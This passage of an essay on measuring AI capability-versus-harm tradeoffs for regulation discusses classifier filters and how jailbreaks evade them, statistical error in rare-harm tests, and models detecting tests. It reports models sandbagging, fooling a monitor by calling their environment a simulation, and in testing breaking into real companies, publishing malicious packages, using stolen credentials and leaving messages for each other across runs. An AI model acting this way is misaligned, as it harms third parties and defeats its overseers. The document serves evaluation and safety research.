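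For a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6, the smallest penalty for harm that met the limit. Higher penalties also met it but sacrificed helpfulness unnecessarily. The system returned highly harmful answers with no penalty, and raising the penalty well above 0.6 made it less helpful for little further reduction in harm. The curve therefore had the same general shape as the invented one.

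Chittepu and colleagues describe the multiplier λ as a "shadow price for harmfulness", but their value of 0.6 is in units specific to their two scoring models, and a different pair would give a different number for the same behaviour. They also had to choose the limit τ before they could calculate λ, so 0.6 is a consequence of that limit and can't be evidence that it was right. Repeating the search for several values of τ would trace out the curve.

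The measured loss of helpfulness from making answers safer also depended on who rated them. When the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the rater, its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed with λ. Someone relying on those scores would have concluded that the penalty had almost no effect on either quality. Chittepu and colleagues think that GPT-4o-mini was merging the two qualities into one overall judgement of each answer. Its two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models used in the main evaluation. Their explanation is reasonable, but the differences between the answers may also have been too small for a general-purpose rater to detect.

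In the same tests, another method achieved the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness by retraining the language model instead of choosing among its answers. A developer willing to retrain could therefore improve on the curve that the 0.6 figure comes from.

### A frontier with a constant slope

A curve need not flatten as the limit loosens. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a decision-maker who wants to use an AI system but doesn't know whether it shares her goals. She must decide which patients get a medical treatment that helps some and harms others. She gains 1 for each patient the treatment helps, loses 1 for each patient it harms, and gets nothing for the rest. She can't tell the patients apart, but the AI system may be able to.

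Fudenberg and Liang use her worst-case payoff instead of expected harm. In the worst case, the AI system works against her and the data give it as much scope as possible to do so. In the best case, everything works in her favour. They plot her best-case payoff against her worst-case payoff and keep the combinations that no other combination beats, which they call the risk-reward frontier.

In the benchmark case, the AI system can use any information, and the decision-maker controls only how many patients it treats. Suppose four in nine patients would benefit, and she has it treat four in nine. A friendly AI system picks exactly the right patients, for an average payoff of 4/9 per patient. A hostile one picks only patients whom the treatment will harm, for a payoff of −4/9. If she has it treat fewer patients, the gain and the loss shrink at the same rate. Each unit of worst-case loss she accepts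 therefore adds exactly one unit of best-case gain, because the same information that helps a friendly system find the right patients helps a hostile one avoid them.

If the curve has a constant slope, a regulator has no particular reason to choose a compromise in the middle. A decision-maker who gives the worst case more than half the weight should ignore the AI system completely, and one who gives it less than half should rely on it fully.

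The decision-maker can get more possible gain per unit of possible loss by limiting what the AI system knows, though the best case is smaller. Suppose she gives it only information that can't single out any group of patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and has it treat one patient in six. The best case is 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, so the possible gain is three times the possible loss. If she gives the worst case five-eighths of the weight, the restricted system is worth 1/36 to her, while the unrestricted one treating four in nine is worth −1/9.

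The decision-maker can also choose which patients to leave to the AI system. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups, in which the treatment helps 4 in 9 of the youngest patients, 7 in 10 of the middle group and 1 in 10 of the oldest. As she worries more about the worst case, she stops relying on the system for the oldest patients first, then for the middle group and finally for the youngest. The youngest come last because their chance of being helped is closest to one half, which makes her own information least useful. If the limits on information stay fixed, the frontier is made of straight segments, and it can bend wherever she hands another group to the system.

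The first version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a simple way to move along such a frontier. If a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI system gets only information that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, even a hostile system can cause at most 1% of patients to receive the wrong treatment. Separating out a larger share of patients raises both the possible benefit and harm.

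These results are theoretical. The one-for-one rate depends on each mistake losing exactly as much as each success gains, and on the decision-maker knowing nothing about how the extra information relates to the outcome.

### What filters cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of its constitutional classifiers. These filters are trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website.

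The team built a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, the test used 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

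Dividing one change by the other gives about one extra refusal in 21,000 conversations for each percentage point taken off the jailbreak success rate. This is a very small increase, but it is an average over the filters' whole effect. Like OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring, it comes without measurements at stricter and laxer settings, so it can't be used to calculate the marginal cost.

Another of the team's tests hints at how the cost rises. On a sample of prompts from the prize competition, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its ordinary safety training. Adding the filter on prompts reduced this to 2%, and adding the filter on answers as well reduced it to 0.5%. The prompt filter therefore removed 12 percentage points and the answer filter another 1.5. If the two filters cost about the same to run, each point removed by the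 answer filter cost eight times as much.

The prototype also shows that a single measurement can mislead. When the team applied its improved methods to the prototype's broader list of forbidden content, the new filters refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, and fewer of the sampled attacks succeeded. The prototype's 44% refusal rate was therefore roughly 25 times what that much protection required. The comparison somewhat favours the new filters, because the participants had designed their attacks against the prototype.

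*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to its earlier classifiers. The researchers found that attackers could defeat the earlier design by scattering a forbidden question through computer code, or by having the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". They responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the prompt that produced it. To reduce the compute this needed, they first added a small filter that decides which conversations the exchange classifier needs to see, and later replaced that filter with a probe. A probe is a simple calculation on the internal activity of the model that is already running, so it adds almost no compute.

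The researchers compared the four designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. These are attacks that extract answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found per million attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
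| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

The two-stage filter beats the previous generation and the exchange classifier on every measure, so a developer drawing the curve would discard both. The only trade-off left is between the two-stage filter and the final system, which costs less to run and has fewer vulnerabilities but refuses slightly more ordinary requests.

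Moving from the two-stage filter to the final system means about 140 more refusals per million ordinary requests, and 3.73 fewer vulnerabilities per million attack queries. To express this as a cost per vulnerability avoided, a regulator would need to know how common attacks are. If one request in a thousand came from an attacker as capable as the testers, the cost would be roughly 38,000 refusals for each vulnerability avoided. If one in a hundred did, it would be about 3,800. The saving in computing costs would offset some of this. The estimate is also fragile because testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, and one more would have doubled the rate. (Errors of this kind need a fuller treatment of their own.)

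Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system requires about 1% extra compute, down from 23.7% for the first version. Within about a year, the extra compute needed for the same or better protection fell by a factor of more than twenty. A limit based on the 2025 measurement would already have been out of date.

### Moving along the curve and shifting it

A developer can reduce harm by giving up more capability, which moves it along the curve, or by finding a better technique, which shifts the whole curve. Anthropic did both with its Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026.

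Fable 5's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin. A wider margin misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more innocent ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards in June. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more innocent requests during routine coding. The company acknowledges this trade-off but doesn't quantify the extra false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate how much capability is gained per unit of allowed harm.

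The technique had given access only to routine defensive work, and Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things, so the harm avoided may have been very small. The step could therefore have been on a steep part of the curve, where a small reduction in harm gives up a lot of capability. However, Anthropic took it while the US government was restricting access to the model, and restoring users' access was presumably quite valuable.

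The biology filter changed in the other direction. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the filter's rules to allow harmless uses in more detail and then retrained it. Blocked biology requests fell by about 85%. Anthropic reports that the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses. If it catches as much as before, the curve has shifted and users gained access with no increase in allowed harm. If it catches a little less, part of the improvement came from accepting more harm. Comparing detection rates before and after the change would show which happened.

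The usefulness lost to a safety filter also depends on what happens to the requests it blocks. Fable 5's biology filter passes them to Opus 5, a capable but less dangerous model, instead of refusing them. A student who asks about cell division probably loses very little, while a professional virologist may lose most of what made Fable 5 useful. Measuring the difference in quality between the two models' answers would therefore be more accurate than counting each blocked request as a complete loss, or as a success because the user got some answer.

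The curve also moves when the model changes. Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cybersecurity work. Its filters give fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more often than Opus 5's. Better filters lowered the cost of safety, while greater ability raised the amount of harm to prevent. A slope measured on one model may therefore not hold for the next.

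### Reasoning lost to safety training

Filters leave the model unchanged, but safety training alters it and can make it worse at other things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces this concern back to image classifiers, which became less accurate when researchers trained them to resist inputs designed to fool them. In language models, an early systematic study found that training on human feedback reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Another team trained a reasoning model on two different sets of safety examples, which gives two points on a curve of capability against safety. As one would expect, the set that made the model safer also reduced its general abilities more.

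Much of this damage may come from the training method. People or other AI models usually write the examples for safety training, so the examples differ from what the model being trained would write. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) hypothesizes that this mismatch causes the damage, rather than the safety lesson itself. The researchers rewrote the examples to match the model's own way of reasoning. Compared with ordinary training on the original examples, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one set of examples and 21.2% with another, while safety held up. The model lost more reasoning ability the further the examples were from its own style.

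A company that had measured the tradeoff using the original examples could truthfully have told a regulator that safety required a large loss of capability. Most measurements of this loss are upper bounds, because a better technique may exist than the best one the developer has tried. The survey finds that improved methods still leave a slight loss. It defines the safety tax as something that training "inevitably" causes, whereas *SAVeR²* leaves room for a tax of zero. A definition that allows for zero seems the better starting point, since researchers should determine by measurement whether a loss is inevitable.

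### Protecting only the riskiest tasks

Developers can also change the curve by applying expensive safeguards only where they are most useful. Suppose a safeguard makes a task 50 times as expensive, perhaps because several models check every step and a person approves the result. Using it on every task would make the product unsellable, but using it on one task in 500 would raise total costs by about 10%.

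An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on the curve. Of a million useful requests, 10,000 concern a dangerous subject and lead to 18 harms, while the other 990,000 lead to 2. A strict filter prevents 90% of the harm wherever the developer applies it, but blocks 10% of useful requests. Applied to everything, it blocks 100,000 requests and prevents 18 harms, or about 5,600 blocked requests per harm prevented. Applied only to the dangerous subject, it blocks 1,000 requests and prevents 16.2 harms, or about 62 requests per harm. Extending it to everything else would block another 99,000 requests and prevent another 1.8 harms, or 55,000 requests per harm.

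A uniform filter loses a moderate, constant number of useful requests for each harm it prevents. If the developer sorts the requests first, most of the reduction in harm comes at a loss of extremely few useful requests per harm prevented, and the rest at a loss of extremely many. The rate changes sharply at 3.8 harms, where the model still completes 99.9% of useful requests.

The multiplier gives the general rule. If each type of task i has its own curve Vᵢ, and the limit applies to total harm, the developer gets the most value by making the slopes equal:

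dV₁/dh₁ = dV₂/dh₂ = … = λ

If preventing one more harm means losing 60 completed requests in biology and 5,000 in coding, the developer should tighten the biology filter and relax the coding filter until the two losses are equal. Total harm can stay the same while more requests are completed. If a type of task causes no harm even without a safeguard, its harm limit has no effect, and the developer can leave it alone.

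Cunningham and colleagues use this approach in their two-stage filter. The first filter, about a third of the size of the second, reads every conversation and passes on roughly 10%. Together they use a little over 40% as much compute as running the large filter on everything, since 1/3 + 1/10 is about 0.43. In the final system, the probe, which uses almost no compute, passes on only about 5.5%. Because the first stage refers suspicious conversations to the second instead of refusing them, it can be wrong quite often without annoying users. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from selective checking. An updated large filter with more efficient engineering accounted for a threefold saving by itself.

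*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that create other agents to help with a task. Most helpers only read, plan and write drafts inside a sandbox, where they can't affect anything outside. Wang sets a budget for the whole task's probability of catastrophe and counts a helper against it only when that helper gets permission to do something irreversible, such as installing new software on a live service. This never gives a worse result than counting every helper at the start, because many never need the permission. When extra authority has diminishing benefits, the best policy is to keep granting it as long as the next increment's value per unit of risk is at least the shadow price. A smaller risk budget generally raises the shadow price, which first rules out the permissions with the least value per unit of risk. Wang tested the idea only on synthetic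 examples, and the guarantee fails if the sandbox leaks.

Selective protection depends on sorting the tasks correctly. In the invented example, if a quarter of the harmful requests on the dangerous subject passed as ordinary ones, the filter would prevent about 12 harms instead of 16, and total harm would be roughly twice what the developer expected. Attackers have a strong incentive to disguise their requests, and the scattered questions that Cunningham and colleagues found were attempts to do so. A wide safety margin in the sorting helps, and it has little downside if flagged requests get a closer look rather than a refusal.

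Wang points out that the average risk measured before actions are sorted can be lower than the risk of the actions that reach a safeguard. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmless and the other half have a 2% chance of causing serious harm, so the average risk is 1%. If an agent handles the harmless actions itself and requests special permission only for the others, every request carries a 2% risk. A developer who used the 1% average would allow twice as much harm as intended, even though the original measurement was correct. Developers should measure the risk of the actions that actually reach each safeguard, and measure it again whenever the sorting changes.

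## Errors in the measured curve

A slope comes from subtracting one small count of harms from another, so chance can easily make it several times too steep or too shallow. More data corrects that error, but it doesn't help if the tests leave out the worst harms or if the model behaves differently because it detects a test.

### Counting rare harms

In the example table, the settings with 2 and 5 harms per million requests complete 88% and 94% of useful requests. If the developer estimates each row from one million requests, the percentages are almost exact, but the harms are not. Counts of rare, independent events have a variance equal to their average, so a true rate of 5 gives counts with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. When the developer subtracts one count from the other, the variances add:

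5 − 2 = 3, with a standard deviation of √(5 + 2) ≈ 2.6

The error is about 45% of the higher count but almost 90% of the difference.

The true slope is 6 points for 3 harms, or 2 points per harm. If the developer counted a difference of 8 harms, the slope would look just over a third as steep, and if it counted a difference of 1, three times as steep. About one time in six, the developer would count no more harms at the looser setting than at the stricter one, and would wrongly discard the stricter one. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the difference would take about 78 million requests at each setting.

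The developer needs fewer requests for the same precision if it runs the same ones at both settings. With a filter, it can save the model's answers and pass them through the filter at each level of strictness. Any harmful answer that gets past the strict filter also gets past the loose one, so the difference is the number of harms that only the strict filter stops. Its variance is 3 instead of 7, the same reduction as from 2.3 times as many requests, and the looser setting can no longer look safer by luck. For capability tests, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that testers can detect differences several times smaller if they compare models on the same questions and average several answers to each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the standard errors of such comparisons and recommends that developers publish them.

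Picking the settings that score best adds a bias. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 1 point, the highest score will on average be 1.5 points too high. Every point on the curve is chosen this way, so the whole curve tends to be too high. Retesting the chosen settings on new requests removes the bias.

### When testers find no harm

At the strict end of the curve, testers may find no harm at all. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

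(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, calculates that 50 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A developer who saw no harm in one million requests could rule out only rates above 3 per million. The true setting could then be either of the first two rows of the table, which differ by 8 points of usefulness.

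Public test suites are far smaller than this. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight, the largest with 2,100 prompts, and calculated how often a model with a given rate of harm would pass without giving a harmful answer.

| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
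| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Finding no harmful responses across 520 prompts is good evidence against a common harm but tells us almost nothing about a rare one. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger test suites and look for other kinds of evidence.

One option is a test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team of skilled attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, that one campaign provides as much information as about 4,400 harmless answers from an ordinary suite looking for a harm rate of one in a thousand. But someone has to establish the 90% figure by running the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur found that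 companies often build such models but almost never report the result. The 10% figure matters just as much, because a team that breaks every model can't distinguish the dangerous ones from the acceptable ones.

Developers can also estimate the risk of rare failures by extrapolating from a smaller test. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 still works once, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this small probability for each test prompt. It then takes the ten highest probabilities and extends the trend to a much larger number of prompts. When the paper used 900 prompts to forecast the misuse risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a serious problem before release, but too coarse to measure the curve's slope, because a tenfold error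 in the harm avoided produces a tenfold error in the cost of avoiding each unit of harm. The method also assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts.

All of these calculations treat trials as independent, and many are not. Test writers often produce prompts in families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If each family has m prompts and the correlation within a family is ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

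n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, three million prompts provide less information than 900,000 independent ones. Testers can reduce this error by writing more families and fewer variations of each.

Trials can become linked without the testers intending it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents in supposedly separate runs of a hacking test left messages for each other in a shared software store, passing on discoveries and continuing each other's work. Anyone who treated the runs as independent would have credited each agent with what the whole group could do.

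### Errors in judging the answers

People can't read a million answers, so developers usually have another language model judge which ones are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it adds about 100 false alarms to the 2 or 5 real harms per million. When the developer subtracts one setting's count from the other's, the difference still averages 3, but random variation in the false alarms raises its standard deviation to about 14. A judge that misses 40% of the harms at both settings shrinks the average difference from 3 to 1.8, which makes the measured marginal cost of safety two-thirds too high.

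*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to allow for this. People label a small sample of answers to estimate how often the judge raises false alarms and how often it catches real harms. The developer then adjusts the pass mark for the judge's errors and for the uncertainty in those estimates. When harm is very rare, people can also check every flagged answer, since there may be only a hundred or so. Those checks remove the false alarms but don't find the harms that the judge missed.

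The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds that the usual standard errors ignore both, and that in applications to safety and political ideology they were 53% to 70% too small. Adding test questions shrinks the stated error but not the uncertainty from the judge and wording, so the results become more misleading as the test grows. A small pilot with several judges and wordings can show how large this uncertainty is.

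A model can also mislead the monitor that judges its actions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of a real attack by its model Claude Mythos 5. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

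### Scores that stand in for value and harm

Even a perfectly measured score may be a poor proxy for what people care about. A one-point drop on a benchmark could mean a thousand worse poems or a thousand missed diagnoses. The number of refusals is a similarly poor measure of harm prevented. A filter might block 1,000 requests for malware, of which 900 come from students and curious people, 90 from criminals who then use another model, and 10 from criminals who give up. It would then have prevented at most ten crimes. A developer who counted all 1,000 refusals as harm avoided would understate the marginal cost of safety by a factor of at least 100.

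A test can also measure the wrong ability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test for finding new security flaws in software. The model may instead remember the flaw from its training data or look it up online. Testers can prevent lookups by cutting off internet access, but that makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet.

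At launch, Fable 5's filters passed blocked requests to an older model, so Fable 5's measured capability depended on how testers scored the older model's answers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, which counted those answers in Fable 5's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure, so readers can see how much the scoring matters.

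Saturated tests, on which models already score close to the maximum, flatten the curve. Suppose a strict filter lowers a model's score on easy programming questions from 99% to 98%, but lowers its success rate on difficult research tasks from 60% to 45%. A developer who used only the easy questions would conclude that the filter barely reduces the model's usefulness. Saturated harm tests have the opposite effect. If the model already refuses every attack in an old test suite, tightening the filter appears to reduce usefulness without preventing any harm. Scores that hardly change between very different settings are a sign of either problem. Harder tasks and attacks that the developer has not trained against will usually restore the difference.

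Test prompts may also differ from the requests models receive in use. Kaur compared two popular suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This matters most for estimates of how many honest requests a filter will block. The implications for estimates of harm are less clear, because the real queries came from ordinary users, and test prompts could still resemble real attackers' prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

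### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test conversations and 333 real ones and asked which were which. They measured the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest.

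It is harder to establish what models do with this ability. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, the first quantitative study of how awareness of a test affects behaviour, finds that this awareness can bias results in either direction. Some models try to pass the test, while others comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing seems to be at stake. The kind of test a model believes it is taking also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Writing such reasoning into the model's answers usually shifted its behaviour in the predicted direction, which suggests that the reasoning was a cause. However, *A Calibrated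 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being in a test.

If awareness of the test halves the measured harm at both settings, from 5 and 2 per million to 2.5 and 1, the measured slope doubles to 4 points per harm, which overstates the marginal cost of safety. A model may also deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging on a test of dangerous skills would hide some of the harm at the loose end of the curve, and therefore much of the benefit of tightening. If a model detects the test only at certain settings, the slope could be wrong in either direction.

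Anthropic faced the opposite problem when it built a simulation of the Mythos 5 attack and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had correctly reasoned that something about the situation was fake. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. The figures are good evidence that the newer models behave better than Mythos 5, but a regulator could not treat them as rates of harm in real use.

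Testers can look for this error by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in monitored real use, or by asking the model which of the two it thinks it is in. They can sometimes correct it too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This correction requires access to the inside of the model, which outside evaluators often lack. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

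### Poorly tuned comparisons

Poor tuning of the safer settings makes the measured cost of safety too high, as it did with Anthropic's prototype filters. The measured cost can also be too low. A developer who spends six months improving the guarded model and compares it with an untuned unguarded one may find that safety has no cost, or even that it improves the model.

Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 shows how such an error can affect a real decision. The company had built some early training exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range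 Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. It no longer believes that they did much to make the model lazy, and it thinks that omitting them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. In a later experiment, researchers continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with a wider range of alignment exercises. They then scored its tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The median score was 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

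The original comparison overstated the cost of safety and understated its benefit. The version without the exercises also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, and employees may have preferred it for that reason. Changing one thing at a time and training each version several times would have helped, though each additional run at this scale is very expensive. A cheaper check is to plot the loss of capability against the effort spent on tuning. If the capability loss is still falling when the developer stops tuning, the measured cost is only an upper bound.

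### Harms missing from the tests

A harm goes uncounted if the tests never give a model the chance to cause it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so whole categories of misuse may be missing from the tests. Before the attacks in 2026, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, so its pre-release tests did not show how badly a model might behave in that situation.

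Some harms are missing because they are correlated. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, turns one request in a thousand into a harm. The expected harm is 10 per million requests, twice that of the 5-harm setting in the table. But 99 times out of 100, testers will find nothing however many requests they run, and the remaining time they will find about a thousand harms per million. The rule of three is no help here, because all the trials share one flaw or its absence. What matters is how many different models, attackers and situations the testers try. Flaws of this kind are also common to every copy of a model, so many users may discover them at once. (Losses dominated by a few enormous events are harder still.)

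Developers can narrow the gaps in their tests by studying past incidents and inviting outsiders to look for harms the company has not thought of. Harms that appear only after release show what the tests left out. If monitoring finds three serious kinds of harm in a year and the tests covered only one of them, the developer should not trust the measured slope for the next model.

### Harm caused by testing

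Measuring the end of the curve with the fewest safeguards requires running a model with few or none, and in 2026 this did real damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company asked models to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

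Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a group of records that its first search had missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a break-in by one of its models during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

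Better containment would have prevented much of this. Anthropic acknowledges that it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and watch the tests as they ran. It now has monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly gets online. Clearer tasks would help too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and 93% of the problems agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. A model that can report a problem as impossible has less reason to look for an answer on someone else's servers. But a sealed, clearly labelled test is easier for a model to recognise as a test, so safer testing can make the measurements less accurate.

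A developer can avoid some of the danger by measuring less of the curve. It can start with the strictest setting and loosen the safeguards one step at a time, stopping once the gain from another step is clearly too small to justify the extra harm. If the curve keeps flattening, as in the example table, no looser setting will be worth choosing, so there is little reason to test one. A developer that stops early will miss any unexpected rise further along, and it still has to run dangerous-capability tests to find out what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. The calculation should also include any harm the tests cause, because a more precise slope is useful only to the extent that it improves the decision.

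## From a measured slope to a threshold

To set a threshold, the regulator needs both the measured curve and a second curve that gives the damage at each level of harm. Even a perfectly measured curve is not enough on its own, because its slope could be the same for a spam filter as for a filter against help with biological weapons.

### The decision rule

Let V(h) be the value that people get from the model at limit h, now measured in money, and D(h) the damage. The regulator wants the limit that makes V(h) − D(h) as large as possible. Raising the limit by a small amount Δh adds about V′(h)Δh of value and D′(h)Δh of damage, so it is worth doing as long as V′(h) is the larger of the two. For smooth curves of the usual shape, the best limit is the one at which the slopes are equal:

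V′(h) = D′(h)

The left-hand side is the shadow price, so the rule selects the limit whose shadow price equals the damage from one more harm.

Suppose each useful request in the example table is worth £0.50. One percentage point is about 10,000 requests, or £5,000.

| Harms allowed per million requests | Value of completed requests | Gain per extra harm, compared with the row above | Value minus damage, at £5,000 per harm | Value minus damage, at £30,000 per harm |
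|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £400,000 | – | £395,000 | £370,000 |
| 2 | £440,000 | £40,000 | £430,000 | £380,000 |
| 5 | £470,000 | £10,000 | £445,000 | £320,000 |
| 10 | £480,000 | £2,000 | £430,000 | £180,000 |
| 20 | £485,000 | £500 | £385,000 | −£115,000 |

If each harm does £5,000 of damage, the regulator should loosen the limit from 1 to 2 and then to 5, because both steps gain more than £5,000 per harm. It should stop there, so the threshold is 5. If each harm does £30,000 of damage, only the first step is worthwhile and the threshold is 2.

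The valuation can be quite rough, because any figure between £2,000 and £10,000 gives a threshold of 5. People who put the damage at £3,000 and £9,000 would therefore choose the same threshold. People who put it at £9,000 and £11,000 would choose different ones, although their estimates are much closer, because the threshold changes at £10,000.

The calculation can also be run in reverse, to find the damage per harm that a limit implies. A regulator who sets a limit of 2 harms, for whatever reason, is acting as if each harm did between £10,000 and £40,000 of damage. If the same regulator lets another product cause the same kind of harm to save £200, the regulator should explain the difference.

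The damage from each harm need not be constant. Banks can absorb a few frauds, but a great many might make people stop trusting online payments. Suppose each of the first three harms per million requests does £5,000 of damage and each one after that does £15,000. Moving from 2 harms to 5 would then gain £30,000 and do £35,000 of damage, so the best of the tested settings would be 2 instead of 5. (For extinction, it is hard to write down a damage curve at all.)

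Comparing one setting with the next can also miss the biggest decision, which is whether to release the model. If each harm did £1 million of damage, the regulator would reject every step towards a looser limit and choose the strictest setting. But that setting provides £400,000 of value for £1 million of damage, so the model should stay switched off. The regulator should therefore add "off" to the table as a row with no harm and no value.

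### Why the knee of the curve is no substitute

The position of the curve's knee, where it stops rising steeply and starts to flatten, depends on how someone has drawn the graph, even though it looks like a property of the model. Choosing the knee as the threshold is therefore not a sound way to avoid putting a value on harm.

Suppose the percentage of useful requests completed is 50 + 10 ln h, where h is the number of harms allowed per million requests. Each doubling of the allowed harm then adds about 7 points. If one unit takes up the same length on both axes, a curve of the form c + A ln h bends most sharply at

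h = A/√2

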